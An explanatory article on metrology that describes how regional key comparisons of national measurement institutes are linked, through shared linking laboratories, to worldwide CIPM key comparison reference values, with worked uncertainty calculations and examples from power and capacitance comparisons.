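# Linking Regional Measurement Comparisons to World Reference Values Through Common Laboratories

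## Why regional comparisons need a link to a world reference value

A national metrology institute keeps a country's measurement standards, as NIST does for the United States, PTB for Germany and NPL for the United Kingdom. The institutes calibrate the instruments that laboratories and factories rely on, and they check one another by measuring the same objects and comparing the results. Since 1999 they have done this under the mutual recognition arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM MRA), through which they recognise one another's standards and certificates. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes the results in a public database, the KCDB. Only some institutes can join any one worldwide comparison. The others join regional comparisons, and laboratories that take part in both link the regional results to the worldwide reference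 value.

Suppose a factory in East Africa sells a powdered drug by weight to a buyer in South America. The factory checks its scales with weights calibrated by its national institute, and the buyer does the same with weights calibrated by its own. Their weighings of a shipment differ by a milligram or two in every hundred grams. Some powder may be missing, or the two institutes may disagree slightly about what a hundred grams is. Both institutes have issued proper certificates, but they have never measured the same object, so the certificates alone cannot show which is the case.

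### Key comparisons and the reference value

Two institutes could compare their mass measurements by sending one weight back and forth. Metrologists call such an object a transfer standard, meaning any artefact, instrument or sample that is circulated for every participant to measure. But 262 institutes now take part in the CIPM MRA, which makes 34,191 possible pairs, and each pair would need a separate exchange for every quantity that both measure. It takes far less work for a group of institutes to measure the same transfer standard, derive one agreed value from the results, and state how far each institute's result lies from it.

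A measurement comparison is a key comparison if a Consultative Committee, the worldwide expert committee for one field of measurement, has chosen it to test the main techniques of that field. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), a guide for the institutes that organise and join comparisons, sets out the rules. A Consultative Committee or the BIPM runs CIPM key comparisons, which are worldwide. A regional metrology organization (RMO), an association of institutes in one part of the world such as EURAMET in Europe or AFRIMETS in Africa, runs regional key comparisons. Only a CIPM key comparison produces a key comparison reference value (KCRV), against which the institutes judge the results of that comparison and of the regional comparisons that follow.

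One participant, the pilot institute, writes the protocol, arranges the travel of the transfer standard and collects the results. The pilot excludes any value submitted without an uncertainty. If a result looks anomalous, the pilot asks the laboratory to check for numerical errors without revealing the size or direction of the anomaly, so the laboratory cannot adjust its value towards the others. If the laboratory finds no such error, the result stands. A laboratory may withdraw a poor result only if the cause lies outside its own performance, such as drift in the transfer standard.

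Nobody knows the true value of a travelling weight, but BIPM treats the KCRV as a close approximation to it. The Consultative Committee agrees how to calculate the KCRV as part of the protocol. Thomas, in *The BIPM key comparison database (KCDB)*, surveyed the reference values that the database contained in April 2005. About 40 % were plain averages of the participants' results, and 18 % were weighted means, in which laboratories with smaller uncertainties count for more. Another 27 % were not averages, because in much of chemistry the pilot prepares each gas sample by weighing its ingredients, which gives each participant its own reference value. For one comparison, of temperature fixed points, the committee decided that it could not safely estimate any reference value, so the participants can only compare themselves with one another in pairs.

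### Uncertainty and correlation

The standard uncertainty of a result, u, is a standard deviation that describes how widely the result might scatter around the right value, taking into account every source of error the laboratory knows of. The expanded uncertainty, U, is u multiplied by a coverage factor, in practice about 2. An interval of U on either side of the result should contain the right value about 95 % of the time.

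Independent errors partly cancel, because one may be high when the other is low. Metrologists therefore add uncertainties in quadrature, which means taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In BIPM's *Key comparison CCTF-K001.UTC* (2025), which compares each institute's clock with Coordinated Universal Time, the Belarusian institute BelGIM has two uncertainty components, of 3.0 and 6.4 nanoseconds. They combine to 7.0 nanoseconds, only slightly more than the larger component, whereas plain addition would have given 9.4. Similarly, when a comparison is linked to a reference value, an extra uncertainty that is small beside a laboratory's own adds almost nothing to the total, while one of equal size raises it by about 40 %.

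Quadrature works only when the errors have nothing to do with each other. If a laboratory weighs two objects against the same reference weight, and that weight is slightly heavier than its label, both results are wrong in the same direction. The correlation coefficient, r, is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how far two errors move together. For the difference between two results a and b, the full rule is

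u(a − b)² = u(a)² + u(b)² − 2 r u(a) u(b)

and for their sum the last term takes a plus sign. Let both results have a standard uncertainty of 0.5 mg. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the difference has an uncertainty of 0.71 mg. If r is 0.9, the uncertainty falls to 0.22 mg, since most of the error is common to both results and drops out when one subtracts them. A linking laboratory, meaning one that took part in both the CIPM and the regional comparison, is useful for this reason. An error that it repeats in both does no harm to the link, so its consistency over time can matter more than its accuracy.

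### Degrees of equivalence

An institute's standing relative to the KCRV is its degree of equivalence. The technical supplement to the CIPM MRA defines this as two quantities: the deviation from the KCRV, and the uncertainty of that deviation at a 95 % level of confidence. With x for the laboratory's result and x_ref for the reference value, the deviation is

d = x − x_ref

and its expanded uncertainty is U(d) = 2 u(d).

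Suppose a weight has a reference value of 100.0004 g, with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 mg, and a laboratory reports 100.0014 g, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 mg. The deviation d is 1.0 mg. If the laboratory's result played no part in the reference value, the two are independent, so the standard uncertainty of the deviation, u(d), is √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54 mg. The expanded uncertainty, U(d), is twice that, or 1.08 mg. The normalized error is the deviation divided by its expanded uncertainty, so En = d/U(d) = 0.93. An absolute value above 1 counts as disagreement, so this laboratory agrees with the reference value, though narrowly.

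Now let the same laboratory be one of those whose results went into the reference value, and let that value be a weighted mean. The laboratory's own error has pulled the mean towards its result, so the two are correlated. The laboratory's weight in the mean is u(x_ref)²/u(x)², or 0.16, and a correlation coefficient of u(x_ref)/u(x), or 0.4, follows from that. Put into the rule for differences, this gives

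u(d)² = u(x)² − u(x_ref)² = 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21

so that U(d) is 0.92 mg and En is 1.09. The laboratory now disagrees with the reference value, although its deviation is the same as before. Thomas notes that some comparisons put a plus sign where the minus belongs and regard this as a conservative estimate. It is conservative in that it overstates the uncertainty. As a test of the laboratory it is lenient, because a larger U makes a given deviation easier to excuse.

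A sound result can have an En value above 1 by chance, because with 95 % coverage about one such result in twenty will lie outside its own interval. In its guidance on comparisons of light measurements, BIPM therefore allows up to one point in twenty to exceed its limit if chance can explain the excess and the outlying points form no pattern across the spectrum.

An institute with a large deviation can still be useful to its customers. On 26 September 2025 the clock of the Hungarian institute BFKH was 3,673.5 nanoseconds behind Coordinated Universal Time, with an uncertainty of 14.8 nanoseconds, which gives an En of roughly 250. Its users can correct for the deviation to within about 15 nanoseconds, but they need a recent figure, because the gap had widened by 246 nanoseconds in 25 days. According to Thomas, the database does not rank participants from worst to best, and the two parts of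 a degree of equivalence, the deviation and its uncertainty, are most useful when read separately in this way.

Each institute declares in the KCDB what it can calibrate and how precisely. On 30 November 2026 there were 26,436 such declarations, according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*. If a comparison contradicts a declaration, the institute's regional organization has ninety days to present a plan to correct the problem. If the problem persists six months after it is detected, the organization must ask the arrangement's joint committee to grey out the declaration.

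### Why one worldwide comparison cannot include everyone

A single comparison in which every institute measured the same weight would give each a degree of equivalence without a link, but it is impractical. Where a transfer standard passes from one laboratory to the next, the BIPM advises the Consultative Committees to admit typically no more than three institutes per region and to finish the circulation within eighteen months, barring exceptional circumstances. These limits are in the 2021 edition of the guide, which the BIPM updated after a committee meeting in September 2025. Three institutes from each of the six regional organizations make eighteen, so each has about a month to receive the object, measure it and send it on. At that pace, circulating it among all 262 participants in the CIPM MRA would take almost 22 years. Many of them work in only one or two fields, so they would not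 all take part in a comparison of any single quantity, but even a quarter of them would need more than five years.

A long tour also makes the comparison less reliable. Transfer standards drift, wear and break, so the longer one travels, the less certain it is that the last laboratory measured the same thing as the first. Moving the standard is laborious because only qualified metrology staff may handle it, someone often has to carry it by hand, and each border crossing requires customs papers. The committee also wants results in time for its next meeting, normally three years ahead.

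Some of these limits loosen when the pilot laboratory sends each participant its own sample, as chemists often do, so that participants do not have to wait for one another. Thirty laboratories then need hardly more time than ten, although the pilot still has to prepare and check the samples and analyse the results. Even then, the entry rules would exclude many institutes. CIPM key comparisons are for laboratories of the highest technical competence from Member States of the BIPM, normally members of the relevant Consultative Committee. Laboratories from countries with the looser status of Associate can take part only by invitation, in exceptional circumstances, and their results do not normally count towards the reference value. The BIPM's report on its work in 2025 gives 64 Member States and 36 Associates at the end of that year. Regional key comparisons are open to all members of the regional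 organization, including Associates, and to suitable institutes that it invites from elsewhere.

The factory's institute and the buyer's institute will therefore probably have taken part in two different regional comparisons, each with its own weight. On its own, a regional comparison can only show how far an institute lies from the average of its neighbours. Say that the factory's institute is 1.0 mg above its regional average, with an expanded uncertainty of 1.08 mg, and that the buyer's is 0.6 mg below its own, with an expanded uncertainty of 1.5 mg. Subtracting these deviations gives the difference between the institutes only if the two regional averages represent the same mass. If they do, the difference is 1.6 mg, its expanded uncertainty is √(1.08² + 1.5²) = 1.85 mg, and En is 0.87, so the certificates seem to agree. But if the African average is 1.0 mg too high relative to the South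 American one, the institutes differ by 2.6 mg, En is 1.41, and the buyer has good reason to complain.

Neither regional comparison can reveal that gap on its own, however many institutes take part. A linking laboratory's results in the CIPM comparison and the regional one together show where the regional average stands relative to the KCRV. Once both institutes have deviations from the KCRV, one deviation can validly be subtracted from the other. The KCRV cancels out of the difference, so it need not be exactly right, as long as both deviations refer to the same one. However, Thomas observes that comparing institutes this way generally gives a larger expanded uncertainty than comparing them directly.

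Metrologists have sometimes decided that no correction was needed. In a comparison of DC voltage ratios, 15 laboratories took part worldwide and 19 in Europe, and the analysts treated the two averages as equal. They argued that a shared systematic error was unlikely because many laboratories had measured the same travelling standard by different methods. This argument is reasonable for large groups with varied methods, but it would be weak for a region of five laboratories that all use the same model of balance.

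### Families of comparisons

Thomas calls the resulting structure a family, with one CIPM key comparison at the centre. Regional comparisons of the same quantity, run to the same protocol, are linked to it through their linking laboratories. Bilateral comparisons, between two institutes, are linked to the central comparison or to one of the regional ones. They are usually held because an institute was not ready in time or thinks its earlier result does not represent what it can do. The linked comparisons never change the KCRV or its uncertainty, but they give more institutes a degree of equivalence. BIPM gives a degree of equivalence from a regional comparison the same status as one from the central comparison.

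Comparisons in the same family usually share part of their names. One family centers on CCAUV.A-K1, a comparison of laboratory microphones run by the Consultative Committee for acoustics. In April 2005 the family had six other members: four regional comparisons, from the organizations for the Asia-Pacific, for eastern Europe and Eurasia, for Europe, and for the Americas; a bilateral follow-up to the Eurasian comparison; and an earlier American comparison with provisional status. Only CCAUV.A-K1 had published results at that date. A more recent comparison, from another family, is APMP.PR-K3.a.1, in which the Chinese and Malaysian institutes compared their measurements of luminous intensity. The final ".1" marks it as a follow-up to a regional comparison. Its final report entered the KCDB on 30 November 2026.

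Links were rare in the early years. On 13 April 2005 the KCDB listed 489 key comparisons, of which 24 were regional comparisons with a completed link to a central comparison. Of these, 15 belonged to EUROMET, the predecessor of EURAMET, and 9 to APMP, the Asia-Pacific organization. Another 13 linked comparisons came from the Consultative Committees, nine on the activity of radioactive substances and four bilateral. Thomas counted 29 families, of which 23 consisted of a central comparison and a single linked one. There were 134 central comparisons with published results, so most reference values applied only to the institutes that had helped produce them or had compared themselves directly with the BIPM.

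The database has since grown, to 1,080 key comparisons on 1 March 2021 and 1,292 on 30 November 2026. On the later date it also held 786 supplementary comparisons, which serve needs that the key comparisons do not cover. The later figures do not separate regional comparisons with a completed link from those still in progress, so no current number corresponds exactly to the 24 of 2005. *KCDB Report to the JCRB* (Picard and Maniguet, 2021), prepared for the joint committee that coordinates the arrangement, gives the nearest guide to the scale of regional work, a breakdown by organizer for March 2021. Of the 1,080 key comparisons, 97 belonged to the BIPM, 529 to the Consultative Committees and 454 to the regional organizations. EURAMET had 176 of the regional comparisons, APMP 144, SIM in the Americas 73, and COOMET, the Eurasian organization, 49. AFRIMETS had 8 and GULFMET, which covers the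 Gulf states, had 4. For the factory in East Africa, this means that its institute may well have to look for a place in another region's comparison before it can have a degree of equivalence.

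## How a regional comparison is set up so that it can be linked

A regional key comparison usually begins in a technical committee of the regional organization, when institutes that did not take part in the worldwide comparison ask to test their standards. The organization can admit institutes from other regions. When COOMET compared measurements of electrical power between 2016 and 2018, institutes from Europe, the Asia-Pacific, the Gulf and Africa also took part, according to the *Final report on COOMET key comparison of power (COOMET.EM-K5)*. Whether a participant receives a degree of equivalence for its result depends on choices the organizers make before the measurements begin.

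Version 1.1 of BIPM's guide to comparisons, CIPM MRA-G-11, covers linking in only a few sentences. In *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, Possolo (2021) explained a task group's proposals for the next version. The proposals left the requirement for a link through shared participants unchanged. BIPM has updated the guide since, so the wording may differ now. The Consultative Committees add guidelines for their own fields. Two of the more detailed sets are CCEM's *Guidelines for Planning, Organizing, Conducting and Reporting Key, Supplementary and Pilot Comparisons* (2017), for electricity and magnetism, and CCPR's *Guidelines for RMO PR Key Comparisons* (CCPR-G6, 2014), for the measurement of light.

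### Proposal and approval

The Consultative Committee must approve a regional key comparison before it starts. In electricity, the regional technical committee first agrees on the proposal and the protocol, and its chair sends both to a working group of the CCEM. After approval, the BIPM's database staff must register the comparison before the measurements begin.

CCEM also bars a region from carrying out a key comparison until the worldwide one of the same scope is complete. Until then, there is no reference value to link to, and the linking laboratories' deviations from it are unknown. If no link is possible, the region should run a supplementary comparison, which can still support its institutes' declared capabilities. The region approves the report of a supplementary comparison itself, but the Consultative Committee must approve that of a key comparison. Requiring the Committee's approval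 makes sense because a linked result enters the KCDB on equal terms with a worldwide one.

In photometry, the regional chair tells the chairs of the other regions that a comparison is coming. Institutes in those regions can then ask to join it instead of arranging their own bilateral comparisons.

### The pilot and the linking laboratories

The regional organization appoints the pilot. CCPR prefers a laboratory that took part in the worldwide comparison but accepts another if enough participants can serve as links. CCPR cares more about the pilot's repeatability than about its accuracy. In a comparison of lamps, the pilot measures every participant's lamps, so its readings connect an ordinary participant to a linking laboratory. If the pilot reads every lamp 0.5 % too high, the error cancels when one result is subtracted from another, but a 0.5 % variation in its readings from week to week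 affects everyone's result.

BIPM requires the two comparisons to share at least one laboratory, because no calculation can link them otherwise, and recommends sharing at least two. CCPR generally requires two. It accepts one only when no more than two participants need a link, and the pilot laboratory then analyses the exercise as a pair of bilateral comparisons. If there is only one linking laboratory, any shift in its measurements since the worldwide comparison carries over undetected into every regional result. If there are two and one shifts, their estimates of the difference between the comparisons disagree, so the organizers can tell that a shift has occurred but not in which laboratory.

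A regional comparison does not always have two linking laboratories. When European institutes began the power comparison EUROMET.EM-K5.1 in December 2003, PTB was the only participant that had also taken part in the worldwide comparison CCEM-K5, according to the final report, *EUROMET.EM K5.1*. Every other participant's degree of equivalence therefore depended on PTB. COOMET's power comparison had two linking laboratories, VNIIM of Russia and NIM, an Asia-Pacific institute in China.

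The choice of participants in the worldwide comparison limits how each region can link to it later. CCEM says that it admits enough institutes from each region to support these links. BIPM lists ten participants in the latest power comparison, CCEM-K5.2017: four from Europe (LNE of France, PTB, RISE of Sweden and VSL of the Netherlands), three from the Americas (NIST, CENAM of Mexico and INMETRO of Brazil), two from the Asia-Pacific (NMIA of Australia and NIM) and NMISA of South Africa. An Asia-Pacific comparison would need both NIM and NMIA to have two linking laboratories from its own region. To have two, an African comparison would need one from another region, and a Gulf comparison would need both from other regions.

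### What a linking laboratory must supply

At one of the ten test points of CCEM-K5.2017, the expanded uncertainty was 4.09 microwatts per volt-ampere (µW/VA) for NMIA and 52.15 µW/VA for NMISA. NMISA could still be an adequate link, because some of its uncertainty may come from errors that it repeats each time.

CCPR therefore also asks that a linking laboratory have small random uncertainties and a scale that has stayed stable between the two comparisons. A laboratory's scale is its own working version of the unit, which it uses to assign a value to each lamp. Every participant must submit an uncertainty budget that separates effects that are correlated between measurement rounds from uncorrelated ones. An error in the laboratory's reference detector would usually be correlated, while the scatter from realigning a lamp would usually be uncorrelated. Participants must also state where their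 scale comes from, because a laboratory that obtained its scale from a linking laboratory shares that laboratory's errors, and the analysis has to allow for this.

The budget determines how much each linking laboratory counts. In the analysis that CCPR recommends, the weight of a linking laboratory is inversely proportional to a sum of squared uncertainties. Apart from terms for the lamps themselves, the sum is

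u_st² + u_r,CIPM² + u_r,RMO²

where u_st is the uncertainty due to any change in the laboratory's scale between the comparisons, and the other two terms are its random uncertainties in the worldwide and the regional comparison. The systematic part does not appear.

Suppose laboratory A has a systematic uncertainty of 0.30 % and a random uncertainty of 0.05 %, laboratory B has 0.05 % and 0.20 %, and u_st is 0.05 % for both. The sum is 0.0075 (%)² for A and 0.0825 (%)² for B, so A receives 92 % of the weight, even though it is less accurate, with a total standard uncertainty of 0.30 % against 0.21 % for B.

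VSL's result in CCEM-K5.2017 shows why stability matters. At the same test point, VSL was 9.74 µW/VA below the reference value with an expanded uncertainty of 9.58 µW/VA, so the magnitude of its En was slightly above 1. VSL is still a good link if it had the same offset when it measured the European travelling standards, but if it changed its equipment in between, the old deviation no longer describes its regional results. Only VSL's own records could show which happened, so the stability term is the hardest for outsiders to check.

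Some protocols do not require the uncertainty budget in the form needed for linking. In EURAMET's *Key comparison of 50/60 Hz power*, the protocol for EURAMET.EM-K5.2018, participants report their Type A and Type B uncertainties. A laboratory works out Type A uncertainties from the scatter of repeated readings and Type B uncertainties from other information, such as a calibration certificate. This division resembles the one into random and systematic parts, but it is not the same. The uncertainty from an error in a reference instrument is normally Type B, but the error repeats from one comparison to the next only if the laboratory still uses the same instrument with the same calibration.

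### A protocol that matches the worldwide one

A regional key comparison should follow the protocol of the worldwide comparison that precedes it, and CCPR adds that the transfer standards should be of the same or a similar type. A linking laboratory's earlier deviation applies to the regional comparison only if it measures the same quantity under the same conditions. EURAMET therefore based its power protocol on that of the CCEM and kept the same ten test points, which combine two voltages with five settings of the timing between voltage and current, all at 5 A and 53 Hz.

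This rule limited a comparison in the Americas. Between May 2010 and March 2012, institutes there measured active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing any. CCEM-K5 had covered only active power, so, as *SIM.EM K5* explains, the reactive results could not be linked to it, even though the travelling standard could measure both reliably.

Organizers can avoid this by choosing extra quantities that have reference values in the parent comparison. In a comparison of 10-picofarad capacitors, EURAMET also lets participants measure a 100-picofarad capacitor. The chain of measurements behind a 10-picofarad value usually includes several steps with a ratio of ten to one, which the second capacitor tests. The parent comparison, CCEM-K4.2017, also has a reference value for 100 picofarads, so the optional results can be linked.

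Laboratories can match the protocol and still work in different ways. BIPM wants the protocol to fix the procedures of the comparison but not how each institute realizes its standard. CCPR tells participants to use the facilities and procedures of their normal calibration service. Customers receive certificates from that service, so they would learn little from a result obtained with special effort.

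The protocol must also allow for changes in the transfer standard. CCPR lets either the pilot measure the lamps before and after the participant does, or the participant measure them before and after the pilot does. The laboratory that measures twice can see whether the lamps changed while they were away. CCPR also stops a participant from reducing its random uncertainty by sending more lamps. The pilot averages the differences over all the lamps but assigns that average the uncertainty that the participant declared for a single lamp.

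Finally, the protocol should state how the pilot will calculate the link. EURAMET's power protocol cites the method used in the previous European comparison and a March 2011 document that describes it. If the pilot chose the method after seeing the results, the choice could favour some participants, or appear to.

Possolo's task group objected to fixing statistical methods so early. It argued that good statistical practice takes the data into account, and that nobody knows before the measurements whether the results will scatter more widely than their stated uncertainties can explain. The task group recommended that participants agree beforehand on how to select a method, then select it once the results are in. The chemistry committee's group for inorganic analysis had already adopted such a procedure for reference values. Agreeing on the procedure beforehand answers most of the worry about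 favouritism, provided that the procedure leaves the pilot little room for judgment. Under the proposal, the protocol still had to describe the link.

### Timing

The European capacitor comparison, EURAMET.EM-K4, follows the order that CCEM prescribes, because its parent comparison has already finished. The parent's reference value for the 10-picofarad capacitors is 0.010 parts per million below their nominal value, with a standard uncertainty of 0.011 parts per million. According to BIPM's KCDB page, *EURAMET.EM-K4*, 21 participants are measuring in 2025 and 2026, with PTB as the pilot. They include the BIPM's laboratory and the Saudi institute, a member of GULFMET.

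The European power comparison finished before its parent, CCEM-K5.2017. PTB started its two loops, each with its own travelling power meter, in January 2019, ten months after measurements had begun in the parent. The 22 European participants finished in December 2020 and January 2021, and EURAMET reported no systematic drift in the meters. The parent's ten participants needed until August 2022 because of customs problems, the pandemic and requests from VSL and NIST to measure again, as Kok, Rietveld and colleagues explain in *Active power at 53 Hz* (2026). The approved report appeared on 8 June 2026, more than five years after the Europeans had finished. It is on the BIPM's website, which now carries the reports received since 1 December 2025 (BIPM, 2026). Earlier reports appeared in a supplement to the journal *Metrologia*.

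The KCDB page for EURAMET.EM-K5.2018 lists its report as a draft that only the participants may see. Eighteen of the 22 institutes did not take part in the worldwide comparison, and they will have no official degree of equivalence from this exercise until the Consultative Committee approves the link.

One advantage of starting early, however, was that the four institutes that took part in both comparisons (LNE, PTB, RISE and VSL) made their two sets of measurements within a few years of each other. The intervals were much longer in the older family of power comparisons, according to the dates in BIPM's *CCEM-K5, EUROMET.EM-K5, EUROMET.EM-K5.1, SIM.EM-K5 and COOMET.EM-K5* and the regional reports.

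| Regional comparison | Measurements | Parent comparison | Interval after the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROMET.EM-K5.1 | from December 2003 | CCEM-K5, 1996–2000 | about 3 years or more |
| SIM.EM-K5 | May 2010 to March 2012 | CCEM-K5, 1996–2000 | more than 9 years |
| COOMET.EM-K5 | 2016–2018 | CCEM-K5, 1996–2000 | 15 years or more |
| EURAMET.EM-K5.2018 | January 2019 to January 2021 | CCEM-K5.2017, March 2018 to August 2022 | none, they overlapped |

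NIM and VNIIM thus had to attest to the stability of their scales over at least fifteen years, during which a laboratory may well replace both its instruments and their operators. A region that waits for the parent comparison's reference value gets its degrees of equivalence sooner after its own measurements, but it relies more heavily on the linking laboratories' claims of stability. CCEM strongly recommends its guidelines, but only the approval process is binding, so organizers have some freedom to choose.

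### From draft to database

After the measurements, the pilot writes the report in three stages. Draft A goes only to the participants, who must all agree to it before it becomes Draft B. The Consultative Committee reviews Draft B, which becomes the public final report once approved. Results can still change in Draft A, so no institute may use it to support a claim about its capabilities. The degrees of equivalence stay confidential until the committee has approved them and they are in the KCDB.

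CCPR gives the pilot six months after the last measurement to distribute Draft A, and another four months to submit Draft B. Before Draft A, the pilot circulates data on the stability of the lamps and the consistency of each laboratory's own measurements, so that participants can judge whether a lamp was faulty before they know which laboratory's result the fault would explain.

The reference value stays fixed when regional results are added to the database. Otherwise, every regional comparison would change the degrees of equivalence of institutes on other continents, even if those institutes had measured nothing new. If linked results did not have equal status, institutes left out of the worldwide comparison because it limits the number of participants would have a lower-status result, however well they measured.

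A linking laboratory keeps its original degree of equivalence, because BIPM lists only one per institute for each measured quantity. With a single linking laboratory, the linking correction h = x − y is also just the difference between its worldwide result x and its regional result y. Adding h to y therefore gives x again, whatever the laboratory measured the second time. The calculation assumes that the laboratory has not changed, so it cannot detect a change. A laboratory that has improved since the worldwide comparison has to show this in another way, for example in a bilateral comparison.

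### The burden on linking laboratories

A linking laboratory therefore measures twice for one official result. In the European power comparison, each participant had to average at least five sets of measurements, pay to ship the meter onwards and insure it against damage on its premises. PTB also supplied one of the two meters and measured both at the start, middle and end of their tours. It had been the only link in the earlier European comparison, and it is now the pilot for capacitance.

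CCPR and CCEM secure linking institutes in different ways. Under CCPR rules, an institute that took part in the worldwide comparison must serve as a link in its own region at least once per round if the region asks. Under CCEM rules, when too many institutes from one region want to join a worldwide comparison, the region must choose among them by how independently each realizes the quantity and how ready it is to take part in later regional comparisons. This gives an institute that wants the prestige of the worldwide comparison a reason to accept the extra work. Neither rule selects for a stable scale, which matters most for the link.

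Regions also divide the work among institutes. For the power comparison, EURAMET gave the analysis and the report to VSL and NPL, the schedule to LNE and the reference measurements to PTB. Europe could do this because it has many large institutes, four of which took part in the worldwide comparison. Where a region has only one or two eligible laboratories, as Africa and the Asia-Pacific do for power, the organizers would have to find a linking laboratory outside the region if one refused, as COOMET did with NIM.

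## Calculating the linking correction

Suppose a linking laboratory's balance always reads too high by the same amount. Its result is 0.5 mg above the KCRV in the worldwide comparison and 0.1 mg above the regional average in the regional comparison. The regional average must therefore be 0.4 mg above the KCRV. If the result from the institute that serves the East African factory is 1.0 mg above the regional average, it is 1.4 mg above the KCRV.

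For each linking laboratory c, the analysts subtract the regional result from the worldwide one:

h_c = x_c − y_c

They combine these differences into a single correction, h, and add it to the result, y, of every laboratory that took part only in the regional comparison. The corrected result, y + h, estimates what that laboratory would have reported in the worldwide comparison.

### Why a constant bias cancels

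Each of a linking laboratory's two results has three parts:

x_c = A + b_c + e_c

y_c = B + b_c + e′_c

Here b_c is the laboratory's constant bias, e_c and e′_c are errors that change from one occasion to the next, and A and B are the positions of the two comparisons' zero points. Subtraction gives

h_c = (A − B) + (e_c − e′_c)

The linking laboratory's bias cancels, leaving only the offset between the comparisons and the errors that change from one comparison to the other. This is why a linking laboratory's consistency can matter more than its accuracy. Adding h to an ordinary participant's result replaces B with A but keeps that participant's own bias, which its degree of equivalence must reflect.

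COOMET's guide for regional comparisons turns this into a rule for uncertainties. Чуновкина (2022), in *Оценивание несогласованных результатов сличений национальных эталонов*, a set of Russian lecture slides from VNIIM, derives it from the correlation between the two results. Let u be the laboratory's standard uncertainty, the same in both comparisons, and u_B the part of it that stays constant. The correlation coefficient is then u_B²/u², and the rule for differences gives

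u(h_c)² = 2u² − 2u_B² = 2S²

where S is the changeable part alone.

*CCEM Comparison of 10 pF Capacitance Standards* (Jeffery, 2000) reports a standard uncertainty of 0.033 parts per million for the Australian institute CSIRO-NML (now NMIA) in the worldwide comparison of 10-picofarad capacitors. The institute derived its unit from a calculable capacitor, a device whose capacitance follows from a measured length. Geometrical imperfections in that device contributed 0.030 parts per million to the uncertainty, and the scatter of repeated observations contributed 0.006. If the errors in two such comparisons were independent, h_c would have a standard uncertainty of 0.047 parts per million. If all errors except the scatter were the same in both, the uncertainty would be 0.008 parts per million, before any allowance for changes in the travelling capacitors.

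### Differences and ratios

Subtraction treats a laboratory's bias as a fixed amount, but the bias of many instruments is closer to a fixed percentage. For such cases BIPM's *Brief guidelines for linking RMO key comparisons to the CIPM KCRV* (2004) give a linking factor, the average of the ratios for the N linking laboratories:

factor = (1/N) Σ (x_c / y_c)

The analysts multiply each regional result by this factor. BIPM recommends a plain average of the ratios only when they are very similar. Otherwise the Consultative Committee may choose to use fewer linking laboratories, a weighted mean or another method. The factor can also convert between units if the two comparisons express their results differently.

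Suppose the worldwide comparison used a lamp of 500 candelas and the regional one a lamp of 250. A linking laboratory that always reads 2 % high reports 510 and 255, so the factor is 2. Another laboratory that reads 4 % low reports 240 in the regional comparison. Multiplying by 2 gives 480, which is correctly 4 % below the worldwide value. The difference method would add h = 510 − 255 = 255 and give 495, only 1 % low, understating the laboratory's error by three quarters.

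CCPR asks analysts to choose between an absolute and a relative model before they calculate anything. In the absolute model, a deviation is an offset in the unit of measurement. In the relative model, the KCRV is 1, all uncertainties are percentages, and a laboratory's deviation is the ratio of its result to the KCRV, minus one. The choice should depend on how the laboratories' errors behave, and it matters most when the two comparisons use transfer standards of different sizes.

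Ratios are not meaningful when the results are small deviations around zero. In the capacitor comparisons described below, NIST was 0.003 parts per million below one reference value and 0.005 above the other, a ratio of −0.6, while the ratio for CSIRO-NML was 3.9. An analyst could instead take the ratio of the whole capacitances, but it gives the same information as the difference. For NIST, that ratio is 1 minus 0.008 parts per million, and the difference is −0.008 parts per million.

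### The 10-picofarad link of 2002

One of the first links under the CIPM MRA joined two comparisons of 10-picofarad capacitors. CCEM-K4, the worldwide comparison, ran from 1996 to 1999 with NIST as pilot and 11 laboratories. EUROMET project 345, the European comparison, ran from 1995 to 1998 with NPL as pilot and 17 laboratories. Delahaye and Witt calculated the correction at the BIPM and reported it in *Linking the Results of Key Comparison CCEM-K4 with the 10 pF Results* (2002).

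The analysts took x_c as the laboratory's deviation from the KCRV and y_c as its deviation from the European reference value. They could not use the raw readings because the comparisons circulated different capacitors, and even within CCEM-K4 one capacitor was about 13 parts per million below its nominal value and another about 10 above. *Intercomparison of 10 pF and 100 pF Capacitance Standards* (Belliss, 1999) explains how the pilot, NPL, obtained the European reference value from the participants' results. NPL measured the capacitor between visits, drew a curve to follow its slow drift, and shifted the curve by the weighted mean of the participants' differences from it.

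BIPM keeps a regional reference value of this kind out of the KCDB, but allows it as an intermediate value in calculating the link. Its exact level does not affect the linked results. If the European reference value were 0.1 parts per million higher, every y would be 0.1 lower and h 0.1 higher, so y + h would stay the same.

Seven laboratories took part in both comparisons. BIPM's *EUROMET.EM-K4* (2002) lists them as the BIPM, LNE, NMIA, NIST, VSL, NPL and PTB, some of which had other names at the time. The BIPM asked each whether it wanted its results used for the link and, if so, how much its measurements might have drifted between the two comparisons. LNE, then called BNM-LCIE, asked to be left out. The inputs for the other six are below, in parts per million, with expanded uncertainties (coverage factor 2).

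| Laboratory | x_c | y_c | h_c | Weight | t_c | t′_c | r_c | s_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPM | −0.018 | 0.022 | −0.040 | 0.125 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| CSIRO-NML (Australia) | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.199 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| NIST (United States) | −0.003 | 0.005 | −0.008 | 0.447 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.006 | 0.060 |
| NMi (Netherlands, now VSL) | −0.772 | −0.570 | −0.202 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.400 | 0.572 |
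| NPL (United Kingdom) | 0.198 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.103 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.084 | 0.126 |
| PTB (Germany) | −0.004 | −0.010 | 0.006 | 0.121 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.116 |

The transfer uncertainties t_c and t′_c allow for unnoticed changes in the travelling capacitors, in the worldwide and the European comparison respectively. The third uncertainty, r_c, is the laboratory's own estimate of its imperfect reproducibility, and has nothing to do with a correlation coefficient. Together they give the uncertainty s_c of the difference h_c:

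s_c² = t_c² + t′_c² + 2 r_c²

The factor of 2 accounts for the laboratory having measured twice, since its results could have varied each time. Like CCPR's weights, s_c excludes errors that are the same in both comparisons. For example, NPL and the BIPM derived their capacitance from the quantum Hall effect and an internationally agreed constant, so any error in that constant affected their results equally in both comparisons.

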